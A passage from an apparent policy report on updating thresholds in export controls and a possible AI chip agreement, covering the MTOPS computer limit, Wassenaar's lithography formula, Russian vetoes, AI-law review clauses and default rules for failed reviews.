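Officials gave even less attention to the military questions. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs, and a 2001 Department of Energy study had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defence officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they thought they could control, not on what the computers could do.

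The decision may still have been right. The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms but argued that the controls had stopped working, because buyers could get much the same result by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. An internal Defense Department analysis of October 2001 contradicted this, and officials there were divided. Later developments supported the State Department's argument, as more than half of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were clusters by late 2004. But the president had not relied on this argument in his report, and had said only that a later review would look at clustering. Even when a reviewing body makes the right decision, the next review can't build on its reasoning if that reasoning was poor.

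A chip treaty's technical body would face the same pressure from companies that know their own plans better than officials do. It could insist on evidence of orders and shipments instead of product announcements. It could also publish its forecasts and compare them with what happened, so that states would know how far to trust the next one. The American case at least had an outside auditor with access to the officials involved. Few international bodies have one, and their member governments would have to create it.

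### Moving first, and changing the unit

The United States announced the new threshold before the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to it. The Arrangement's agreed level was still 28,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department insisted that the American level was formally still 28,000 too, with an exception up to 190,000 for the countries concerned. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same, and that other members had complained about it. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

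In December 2002, eleven months after the American announcement, Wassenaar's members also adopted the 190,000 MTOPS threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003) added the new figure to the main US control list a year later. The members had little reason to resist, since most had wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. In an AI agreement, a government that relaxed its threshold early would break its obligations, and the others might respond by withholding their declarations.

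All seven revisions changed the threshold but kept the unit, MTOPS. In 2000, GAO recommended that agencies develop new measures of performance because officials and companies considered MTOPS outdated. The Commerce Department answered that Congress had written the unit into law, so officials could not drop it. In 2002, the State Department added that the other Wassenaar members would not accept one alternative, adjusted gigaflops. Yet by 2006 those members and the United States had replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which likewise counts weighted floating-point operations.

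The technical body may need the authority to review what a chip threshold measures as well as where it is set. A body that could only choose between 7 nm and 16/14 nm would help little if companies began making capable AI processors without HBM, or if "7 nm" came to describe several different processes. States may want a stricter procedure for changing the measure than for changing the level, because a new measure can cover plants that no one had in mind at signing.

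### Review clauses in AI law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain review clauses for their training-compute thresholds. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who reviews it | European Commission | California Department of Technology |
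| Who decides | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | State legislature |
| When | "When necessary" | Every year, first by 1 January 2027 |

The European procedure is the stronger of the two because inaction doesn't block a change. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

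The Commission had not used this power by the spring of 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, lists a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But on 9 April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, and that it had not committed to doing so. Dozens of models were about to cross the threshold. Public reports do not make clear whether the Commission acted later in the year. The Act sets no deadline for an update, so the Commission could easily have left the threshold unchanged.

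The Act also gives little guidance on which way to move the threshold. The text reproduced on ai-act-law.eu lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the figure so that it reflects "the state of the art". Better algorithms are a reason to tighten the threshold, but more efficient hardware lets more developers cross it, which is a reason to relax it if the law is meant only for the leading models. The Commission would have to decide which matters more, and someone could object to either choice by arguing that the Act supports the other.

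California's clause has a clearer aim but less force. The Department of Technology must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on frontier AI models. It should prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before they start training whether the law will apply to them. These criteria would also suit a chip threshold. But the department can only report to the legislature, which does not have to act. The first report was not yet due in early December 2026, so it was too early to judge how well the clause works.

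Under the AI Act, the Commission can also decide that a model poses a systemic risk even if its developer used fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it should be exempt. In a chip agreement, a technical body with similar powers could bring a 28 nm plant under the agreement's rules if it had begun making AI processors, or exempt a 5 nm plant that made only phone chips, without waiting for the next review. But each addition would single out one company in one country, whose government would probably contest the decision.

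## How the Wassenaar Arrangement updates its lists

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement update their technical lists by consensus almost every year. One entry sets a threshold for lithography machines, which are used to produce chips, and the members have moved that threshold four times since 2002.

### Members and decisions

The Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 states in 1996, according to the *General Debate Statement* (2026) by György Molnár, who heads its secretariat. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea, where most of the companies that make advanced chip equipment are based. Russia is also a member, but China and Taiwan are not.

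The members keep one list of weapons and another of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The third of the dual-use list's nine categories covers chips and the machines that make them. Each member promises to use its own laws to control exports of everything on both lists. This promise is political, and according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Washington non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, no treaty binds the members and the Arrangement has no formal way to enforce compliance.

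Wassenaar updates its lists by consensus, so any member can veto a change. Members of CoCom, the Cold War body of 17 Western-aligned states that preceded it, had the same power, so the difference between the two is smaller than NTI suggests. But a Wassenaar government that dislikes a change can also let it through and then apply it late or not at all.

### From a proposal to national law

A change starts with a proposal from a member government. In one well-documented case, American officials studied the foreign supply of dry-etching machines, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer, and concluded that customers in China could already buy equivalent machines there. In May 2015 they let exporters ship such machines to civilian customers without individual licences. That December, Wassenaar's members deleted the entry from their list because of a finding of foreign availability, according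 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The United States removed it from its own list in September 2016.

Governments usually submit proposals early in the year. The Experts Group, which consists of technical officials from the member states, discusses them at meetings between spring and autumn. If the officials cannot agree on a text, the proposing government can drop the proposal or try again the following year. The plenary of all member states normally meets in Vienna in early December and approves the agreed texts. A proposal therefore takes about ten months to be approved.

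The members can update the lists faster when they want to. A list published by the Wassenaar Arrangement includes changes that two of its working groups made at a joint meeting on 5 April 2005. Governments approved them in writing by 3 June, without waiting for the December plenary. Two months is short for an international decision, though these changes presumably met little resistance.

The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes changes to its lists soon after its plenary meetings. Its *Summary of Changes* (2006) is dated to that year's plenary. In 2011 the secretariat issued the new lists eight days after the meeting and a correction two months later, according to the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2012).

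The longest and least predictable wait is for national rules. Members are supposed to put changes into their own law as soon as possible, but they have no deadline. For twelve plenaries between 2002 and 2018, the median delay before the main American rule took effect was about eight months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2003 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2004) had the shortest delay, at under five months, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) had the longest, at 21 months. The European Union, whose list applies to the Dutch lithography company ASML, has often taken about a year.

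A proposal takes roughly a year and a half to become American law, with ten months before the plenary and eight months after it. Part of the delay is ordinary drafting work. After the 2015 plenary alone, officials had to revise 58 entries in the American list. That package also relaxed the limit on computer speed, which required the president to send Congress a report. He sent it in June 2016, six months after the plenary, and waiting for it may have delayed the other changes too.

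Some changes took far longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2008 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2009) postponed the changes to night-vision equipment because the items were sensitive and the procedures complex. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) adopted them in July 2012, along with other night-vision changes that dated back to December 2007, more than four and a half years earlier. The 2012 rule also included a change from 2008 that officials had left out by mistake.

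A member can also reconsider a control after agreeing to it. In 2013 the members agreed to control some software for breaking into computers. When American officials proposed rules to apply this in May 2015, security researchers objected that the rules would obstruct legitimate work, and in March 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. The United States did not adopt a revised version until October 2021.

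If the members make no decision, the old lists stay in force. This happened in 2020, when they cancelled all their meetings because of the pandemic and kept the 2019 lists. They agreed on some updates in 2021 even though they did not hold another plenary until late 2022, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

### The lithography limit since 2002

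The lithography entry uses the minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), which is the finest pattern a machine can print according to a formula in the list. Exporters need a licence if a machine's MRF is at or below the limit. Better machines have smaller MRFs, so lowering the limit relaxes the control.

The table lists each change with the frontier node at the time of the plenary. The fifth column shows how many chip generations the limit was behind that node before and after the change. The last column compares the limit with the half-pitch of the finest wires at the frontier. The wire spacings are Intel's published figures for its first four processes in the table and the industry roadmap's figure for 2 nm.

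| Members agreed | In US rules | Limit | Frontier node | Generations behind | Limit ÷ frontier half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | December 2003 | 500 → 350 nm | 130 nm | 4 → 3 | 2.9 → 2.0 |
| December 2004 | July 2005 | 350 → 180 nm | 90 nm | 4 → 2 | 3.2 → 1.6 |
| December 2010 | May 2011 | 180 → 95 nm | 32 nm | 5 → 3 | 3.2 → 1.7 |
| December 2014 | May 2015 | 95 → 45 nm | 14 nm | 5 → 3 | 3.7 → 1.7 |
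| No change by December 2025 | – | 45 nm | 2 nm | 8 | 4.5 |

The limit has always lagged the industry, and until 2014 it did so by a fairly steady margin. Members lowered it once it was around three times the frontier's half-pitch or a little more, each time to between 1.6 and 2 times. Nothing in the public record suggests that they were aiming for this ratio, and they may simply have acted whenever equipment makers complained enough. Since 2014 the limit has stayed at 45 nm while the frontier has advanced five generations.

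Although the members meet every year, they changed this entry at intervals of two, six and four years. They changed other chip-equipment entries in between. In 2003, for example, they revised the limits for deposition machines, which lay down thin films on the wafer, and in 2006 they added an entry for imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the wafer's coating instead of projecting it with light.

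American officials gave little explanation for the changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule applying the 2002 decision listed the new figure without giving a reason. The bureau (2011) described one part of the 2010 change, a revision to the formula, as keeping up with technology. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) says the new limits for 2014 reflected progress in lithography machines and in the feature size of advanced chips that matter to armed forces.

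According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2004 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2005), the members agreed in 2004 to relax the limit for certain deposition machines to 180 nm, then adopted the same limit for etching and lithography machines so that the entries would match. But the lithography entry also covered any machine whose light had a wavelength shorter than 350 nm, however coarse its patterns. Common machines of the time used 248 nm light and would have stayed under control, so the members also lowered the wavelength limit to 245 nm.

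Seven years later, in December 2011, the members dropped the deposition entry that had prompted the lithography change. They had concluded that such machines were widely available and were mostly used to make consumer goods, and that there had never been a good reason to control only one type of deposition machine.

Linked entries can also become inconsistent. In December 2012 the members narrowed the control on certain masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, to cover only masks for machines with wavelengths below 245 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) explained that this matched the lithography entry. Two years later the members changed the lithography wavelength to 193 nm, but the American rule describes no matching change for masks. An AI agreement could have the same problem if its production threshold appeared separately in a definition, a reporting form and an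 inspection rule. It would be safer to write the figure once and have the other clauses refer to it.

### The constant in the formula

The formula for the minimum resolvable feature size is

MRF = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the machine's light. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and a wider cone prints finer patterns. K stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, the design of the mask and the angle of the light. Chipmakers reduce K over the years by improving these, often without buying a new machine. The wavelength and aperture come from the manufacturer's data sheet, but the members write K into the list as a constant.

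The best machines using 193 nm light put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Engineers call this immersion lithography. With K at 0.35, the value the members chose in 2010, the formula gives

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

so the machine is outside a 45 nm limit and needs no licence. With K at 0.25 it gives

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

and the same machine does need one. To reach 45 nm with K at 0.35, a 193 nm machine would need an aperture of 1.5, which no machine using water can achieve.

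When the members agreed on the 45 nm limit, chipmakers were already using immersion machines to print lines about 40 nm wide in a single exposure. The formula therefore placed these machines outside the limit, even though they could print lines finer than 45 nm. Factories can print much finer patterns by exposing a layer several times and fitting new lines between the old ones. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, with wires spaced 40 nm from center to center, a half-pitch of 20 nm. China's SMIC has also used immersion machines to make 7 nm chips.

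Dividing each limit by its K gives the largest ratio of wavelength to aperture that the feature-size test covers, which shows what the members actually changed. The test doesn't cover machines with a higher ratio, though they may still need a licence because of their wavelength.

| Version | Limit | K | Largest wavelength ÷ aperture covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, 2002 | 350 nm | 0.70 | 500 nm |
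| Wassenaar, 2004 | 180 nm | 0.45 | 400 nm |
| Wassenaar, 2010 | 95 nm | 0.35 | 271 nm |
| Wassenaar, 2014 | 45 nm | 0.35 | 129 nm |
| United States, 2023 | 45 nm | 0.25 | 180 nm |

In 2004 the published limit fell by almost half, but the ratio fell by only a fifth, because the members also reduced K to 0.45. That value was out of date when they adopted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that most lithography machines then in use achieved a lower K. In 2010 the limit again fell by nearly half, and the ratio fell by about a third.

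In 2014 the members lowered the limit in the feature-size test but left the constant K unchanged, so the highest ratio of wavelength to numerical aperture that the test covers fell by more than half, to 129 nm. They also changed the wavelength test from "shorter than 245 nm" to "shorter than 193 nm", so it no longer covered machines using 193 nm light. Only the feature-size test could still cover those machines, and an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 has a ratio of 143 nm, just above the new cut-off. The change therefore removed the best machines of that generation from Wassenaar control. Officials described it as a modernization, and their explanation does not mention immersion machines.

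This also helps explain why the limit has not moved since. The only more advanced machines on the market use extreme-ultraviolet light at 13.5 nm, and the wavelength test covers all of them. Even without that test, the formula would give about 14 nm for a standard extreme-ultraviolet machine, so any limit between 15 and 49 nm would cover the same commercial machines as 45 nm does. Equipment makers therefore had nothing to gain from moving the limit from 45 to, say, 20 nm, even though the table of chip generations makes it look badly out of date. Governments had a reason to tighten it only if they wanted to include immersion machines again.

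In October 2023, the United States kept the 45 nm limit in its own rules but changed K to 0.25, which raised the cut-off ratio from 129 to 180 nm. Of the machines this brought within the limit, it restricted only those that align successive exposures to within 2.4 nm, a precision that matters when a factory exposes the same layer several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described its new equipment controls as national measures pending adoption by Wassenaar.

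A K of 0.25 should not go out of date in the same way, because it is the physical minimum for evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, but it does not account for repeated exposures. The members could also remove K from the rule and write the limit as a ratio, such as "wavelength ÷ aperture of 180 nm or less". This would be harder to misread than "45 nm", which people easily mistake for a process node.

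Production thresholds can contain similar constants, such as the cell geometry behind the American memory limit of December 2024 or the number format behind an H100-equivalent. The parties would have to decide in advance whether a technical body may change them. Otherwise a government could treat a change to one as a technical correction even if it meant that dozens more factories had to be declared.

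### The plenaries of 2025 and 2026

At their plenary on 3–4 December 2025, members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed-surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no change to chip production equipment, but it gives only examples and could omit a small change.

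A year earlier, members had clarified an entry on coated wafers for chipmaking, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). That statement does not mention lithography either. Members have meanwhile added chip-equipment controls nationally; the full title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) refers to controls by "international partners".

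The 2026 plenary is due to meet in Vienna in December. South Korea chairs the plenary, and the Netherlands still chairs the Experts Group. No outcome was public by 5 December.

### What a declaration regime could use

Wassenaar's lists control exports. A Dutch company needs a licence to ship a listed machine abroad, but the Netherlands does not have to tell the other members how many such machines its own factories use or what they make. Members do exchange information about exports to non-members, which is the closest thing Wassenaar has to a declaration, but nobody inspects factories to verify it.

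The reasons for relaxing an export control often don't apply to a declaration requirement. Wassenaar's members deleted the etching entry because Chinese customers could buy equivalent machines elsewhere, so the control was pointless and cost exporters sales. An AI agreement would still need to count a factory that used those machines. If anything, it would need to count more carefully once the machines were widely available, because more states could build such a factory.

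Consensus was also easier to reach for lithography than it would be for declarations. All four changes relaxed the limit, which let equipment makers in member states sell more machines. China, the most important customer, had no vote. China would probably be a party to an AI agreement, and a tighter threshold would add to its own reporting duties. Wassenaar's members have tightened other entries and added new ones, so a consensus rule does not prevent tightening. But the lithography changes are little evidence of whether states would agree to a change that mainly burdened one of them.

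Late national rules would do more harm under a declaration regime than they do under Wassenaar. When Wassenaar relaxes a control, a slow government mostly holds back its own exporters, who then press it to catch up. If an AI agreement tightened its threshold, a slow government would leave the other parties without data, and its chipmakers would have no reason to press it to act because the delay would spare them some work. Each change would therefore need to take effect on the same date for all parties, as adjustments to the Montreal Protocol do, and states would have to prepare their laws in advance.

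Wassenaar's regular meetings would be easier for an AI agreement to copy. The same officials meet every year to consider many proposals, and a change to one entry rarely draws political attention. But an AI agreement with a single threshold would have much less to discuss at each meeting, so any proposal to change that threshold would attract more attention.

Wassenaar members can also attach a "validity note" to a new control, which makes it lapse on a set date unless they renew it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2005) records that members deleted five such notes, including one they had added two years earlier for an electronics cooling system, apparently because they had tried the controls and decided to keep them. Similarly, a state unsure whether 28 nm plants matter for AI might accept a two-year duty to declare them even if it would refuse a permanent one.

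When the United States relaxed the lithography limit in 2003 and 2005, machines that left the main list still needed licences for export to a few countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. An AI agreement could similarly require only a short yearly form from plants that leave its main list when a threshold is relaxed.

Negotiators could define declarable factories by their lithography machines. A plant could be declarable if it has at least one machine whose ratio of wavelength to numerical aperture is at or below a set figure. An inspector can identify a machine from its model number far more easily than a process node from a finished wafer, and can check the machine against the manufacturer's sales records. A machine the size of a bus is also hard to hide from an inspector inside the plant.

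A cut-off of 180 nm would cover every plant with the best immersion machines. Chipmakers began using immersion at around the 45 nm generation, so the rule would cover nearly all plants at 28 nm or better. That is close to the floor in Scher and colleagues' draft, and it would capture unintended plants to much the same extent. A cut-off of 129 nm would cover only plants with extreme-ultraviolet machines, leaving out the Chinese 7 nm plants that make Huawei's AI chips. The two cut-offs differ only because they use different values of K.

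A rule based on machines would have its own gaps. Sales records would not include machines that a state had built for itself, and China is trying to develop its own immersion lithography. Knowing which machines a plant has is also not enough to tell how many AI chips it makes with them. But a plant's owner could not take the plant off the list by renaming its process, and the threshold would need updating only when a new kind of lithography reached factories or an old kind became useful for AI again.

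## What happens when states cannot agree on an update

Wassenaar's members were able to relax their lithography limit four times because no member ultimately objected. Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has repeatedly refused to consent to new controls, and the other members have spent years finding ways around its refusals. An AI agreement that changed its production threshold by consensus would run the same risk. A refusal would also be harder to work around, because the refusing state might be the one whose factories the others most wanted to count.

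### Russia's veto

Four groups of states coordinate export controls, and Russia belongs to three of them, including the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers Russia's vetoes arguably the biggest problem these groups face. Wassenaar's members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and industrial 3D printing, and many members later adopted those controls on their own.

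Wassenaar members negotiate in private, so there is no official list of what Russia blocked. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cited only reports of Russian vetoes, such as testimony to the US Senate. The best public evidence is the list of dual-use goods that the EU adopted in September 2025, which includes controls that EU governments had supported in Wassenaar without success. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the chip-related additions cover machines for lithography, etching and depositing thin films; scanning electron microscopes; masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography; and some advanced programmable chips. The quantum additions include quantum computers and the cooling systems and electronics they need. Some of these items may never have faced a veto, because the same update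 also made changes that the export-control groups had agreed on.

Russia did not block every change. It seems to have allowed routine ones and refused new controls on the most advanced technology. SIPRI found that the four groups adopted small numbers of changes in 2022, and its *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records further "incremental updates" in 2024. SIPRI found the same for 2025, when the changes concerned items such as cameras and parachutes.

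That record is less encouraging for an AI agreement than it seems, because if the agreement had a single production threshold, the parties would have no routine entries to update while they argued about that threshold.

Russia does not cause every delay in updating the Wassenaar control list. A new technology could take up to three years to reach the list, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The United States has also become less involved. SIPRI cites a report that the Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

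The other members cannot remove Russia, because the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and creating one would need Russia's consent. Russia can also block new members, and The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* describes one such veto, which was unrelated to technology.

### Controls outside Wassenaar

Spain and the Netherlands adopted national control lists in May and June 2023. The Spanish list included quantum computing and 3D printing, and the Dutch one covered chipmaking equipment. France, Britain, Canada and Italy followed in the first seven months of 2024. Germany added quantum computers and cryogenic cooling units on 23 July, according to Noerr's *Germany expands export controls on emerging technologies* (2024).

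The United States then gave other governments a reason to match its controls. Under a rule of 6 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to export certain chip, quantum and 3D-printing items anywhere in the world, but waives it for countries with equivalent controls. The waiver applies item by item, so a country that controls quantum computers but not etching machines gets it only for quantum computers. The rule also covers the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers use at the newest nodes.

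The bureau lists the eligible countries in a table on its website and can update the table without asking any other government. It added Denmark, Finland and Japan within two weeks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls and qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

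The European Union has no legal power to write its own common export controls, except for surveillance technology. It can only copy commitments that its members have accepted elsewhere, so a Russian veto in Wassenaar also blocked updates to the EU's list. National lists filled some of the gap but were easy to avoid. The European Commission pointed out that a Spanish company that could not export a product directly might sell it to a customer in another EU country, who could then legally export it from there.

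The Commission's January 2024 white paper suggested that it could update the common list by itself if the member states confirmed that they had taken on the new commitments internationally. All 27 confirmed this on 23 May 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) says the states accepted these commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar had not added the items to its lists. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) gives the common name for this arrangement, "Wassenaar minus one". Neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected, and the list took effect on 15 November 2025, almost 22 months after the white paper.

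Britain added similar entries a month later, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The allies' quantum controls are now largely the same but legally separate, according to a think-tank analysis described in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). So the workaround succeeded, but it took more than three years from the start of the vetoes, even among governments that mostly agreed.

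### Why treaty partners cannot work around a veto

An export control restricts a government's own companies. If the states that support a new control make 95% of the machines it covers, they can restrict 95% of the supply even when another state blocks agreement. Russia makes very little advanced chip equipment, so its absence would barely reduce the share they can restrict.

A declaration threshold is different, because each party accepts it to learn about the others. Suppose tightening the threshold from 7 nm to 28 nm would add 60 plants, 40 of them in a state that refuses the change. If the other parties go ahead without that state, they will report 20 plants to one another and learn nothing about the 40 that worried them. Allies could probably have shared the information about the 20 without a treaty.

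The other parties could retaliate by withholding some of their own declarations. That would give the blocking state a reason to reconsider, but everyone would have less information in the meantime. It would also be odd to punish a state for using its right to say no.

A better idea, borrowed from the American licence exception, is to attach a benefit to accepting the new threshold. An agreement could require states to accept the latest threshold before they get easier access to chipmaking machines or the free trade in advanced chips that Scher and colleagues' draft allows among its parties. China might declare more plants to get such access. But the United States would have to offer technology that it currently withholds.

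### Why a state would block

The simplest reason for a state to block an update is that the old threshold suits it. A state that makes AI chips at 16/14 nm benefits from a threshold at 7 nm, because its rivals report their production while its own plants stay off the list. It has no reason to agree to a tighter threshold. A state with many ordinary plants at 7 nm would like the threshold relaxed, but a rival that benefits from seeing its production figures can refuse.

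For example, Pakistan has since 2009 blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. It can do this because the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks would take place, works by consensus. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. Other governments have been unable to change its mind, mainly because it objects to the substance of the treaty and not its wording.

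A state with no strong view on the update may also refuse it to get something else. Turkey held up Sweden's entry into NATO for about twenty months. In January 2024, days after the Turkish parliament approved it, the US government cleared a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. American officials had other reasons to want the sale, but members of Congress had openly linked it to Sweden's entry. In an AI agreement, China could ask for relief from export controls in return for accepting a new threshold, and the United States could ask for concessions on trade.

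Russia's motives are probably mixed. CSIS reports that Russia sees Wassenaar as a way to keep its international standing, prevent the Arrangement from being used against it, and stop proposals that could harm its economy or security. Russia gains little from exporting quantum computers, so it may be using these vetoes mostly to frustrate governments that have sanctioned it. If so, technical evidence about quantum computers would not resolve its objections.

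### Three default rules

The result of a failed review depends on the default rule. In the table's example, the threshold is 7 nm and one state refuses a proposal to tighten it to 28 nm.

| Default rule | After the failed review | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The old threshold stays | Only plants at 7 nm or better are declarable | States that make AI chips on older nodes |
| The threshold lapses | No plant is declarable | States that would rather keep their own secrets than learn others' |
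| A provisional change stands | Plants at 28 nm or better are declarable until the parties agree otherwise | States that want the extra data, and whoever drafts the change |

Suppose states cannot agree on a proposal to relax the threshold to 5 nm, which would exempt 7 nm plants from reporting. Keeping the old threshold in force benefits states that want data on those plants, while applying the change provisionally benefits the plants' owners. If the threshold lapses instead, no plant has to report, which benefits those who want to keep their production secret, whether the proposal was to relax the threshold or to tighten it.

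Most agreements keep the old rule in force, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does. This preserves existing limits during a dispute, but a state that refuses the change loses nothing by waiting. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, so a state making AI chips on undeclared older nodes would gain from each year of delay.

A lapse puts pressure on states that value the agreement, but the state blocking the update may not be one of them. A UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea under a mandate that the Security Council had to renew every year. SIPRI notes that Russia vetoed the renewal in 2024 while itself openly violating the arms embargo on North Korea. The veto ended the panel's work. An AI agreement whose threshold lapsed after a failed review would give the same power to any party that regretted signing.

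The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a default that a veto could not block. If a participating state complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, including the one that had complained. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop it. SIPRI lists the renewed arms embargo on Iran among that year's developments. Russia, China and Iran called the result legally void. Even when a default settles what the rules are, a government that rejects the outcome may not comply.

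A provisional change would therefore work best if it imposed little on the state that opposed it. The agreement might allow the technical body to tighten the threshold by at most one generation for two years, requiring only a short form and no inspections. The emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default, since changes made under it end after thirty days unless the council approves them.

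Whoever writes the provisional change would also gain influence over the final one. If the technical body announced a provisional threshold of 28 nm, a state that preferred 16/14 nm would have to persuade the others to change it, whereas before it only had to refuse the update. States would therefore fight harder over who runs the technical body.

### How long an update takes

Suppose the parties hold a review every *c* years and each review succeeds with probability *p*. On average they need 1/*p* reviews to get one success, so

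expected wait = c ÷ p

If states review the thresholds every three years and have a 50% chance of agreeing on an update each time, the average wait for an update is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years. The table gives the wait in years for other values.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every year | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Review every 3 years | 3.3 | 6 | 15 |
| Review every 5 years | 5.6 | 10 | 25 |

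If states review the threshold every three years and have even odds of agreeing each time, the average wait for an update is six years. Computing needs that fall threefold a year would fall by a factor of 729 in that time. The wait could also be much longer, since there is a one in eight chance that the first three reviews all fail, which would leave the original threshold in place for at least twelve years.

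Failed reviews make the threshold older than the review interval suggests. If reviews took place every three years and all succeeded, the threshold would be a year and a half old on average. If each review independently had a 50% chance of failing, the average would be four and a half years. The general formula for the average age is c(2 − p) ÷ 2p, where c is the review interval and p is the probability that a review succeeds.

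More frequent reviews help less if they make the parties less willing to agree at each one. Reviews every three years with even odds of agreement take six years on average to produce an update, and so do annual reviews with a one in six chance. Governments would therefore have to become a third as likely to agree at each review before annual reviews lost their advantage, which seems unlikely if the reviews are routine.

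Under a consensus rule, *p* depends heavily on the number of parties. If each government independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 54% for twelve governments (0.95¹²) and 12% for Wassenaar's 42 members. A smaller agreement can still be harder to update. If the United States and China were the only parties with a veto and each had a 70% chance of agreeing, the probability would be 49%.

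The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the reviews are independent. A government that refuses an update at one review usually has the same reasons to refuse at the next. Suppose relations between the parties are equally likely to be good, with *p* at 0.9, or bad, with *p* at 0.1, and do not change. The probability of success at the first review is still 50%. But with reviews every three years, the average wait for an update is now 3.3 years in the good case and 30 in the bad one, or almost 17 years overall. Wassenaar since 2022 looks much more like the bad case than like a series of independent 50% chances.

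The best way to shorten the wait is therefore to ensure that refusing an update no longer keeps the old threshold in place. If a provisional threshold applied until states agreed, delay would be less attractive. If that raised *p*, the chance of agreement at each review, from 0.5 to 0.8, the average wait with reviews every three years would fall from 6 years to 3.75.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's silence rule

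The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure of this kind, and its 193 parties have used it against the wishes of a major power. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare plants that make certain chemicals. Its annex sorts these chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to common industrial chemicals. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on the third schedule must generally be declared. The schedules serve much the same purpose for chemical plants as a production threshold would for chip factories.

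An ordinary amendment to the convention is very hard to pass. A single state can block it by voting against it at a special conference, and if none does, every state that voted in favour must still ratify it. Changes to the schedules follow Article XV's simplified procedure, which also applies to administrative and technical changes in most of the other annexes.

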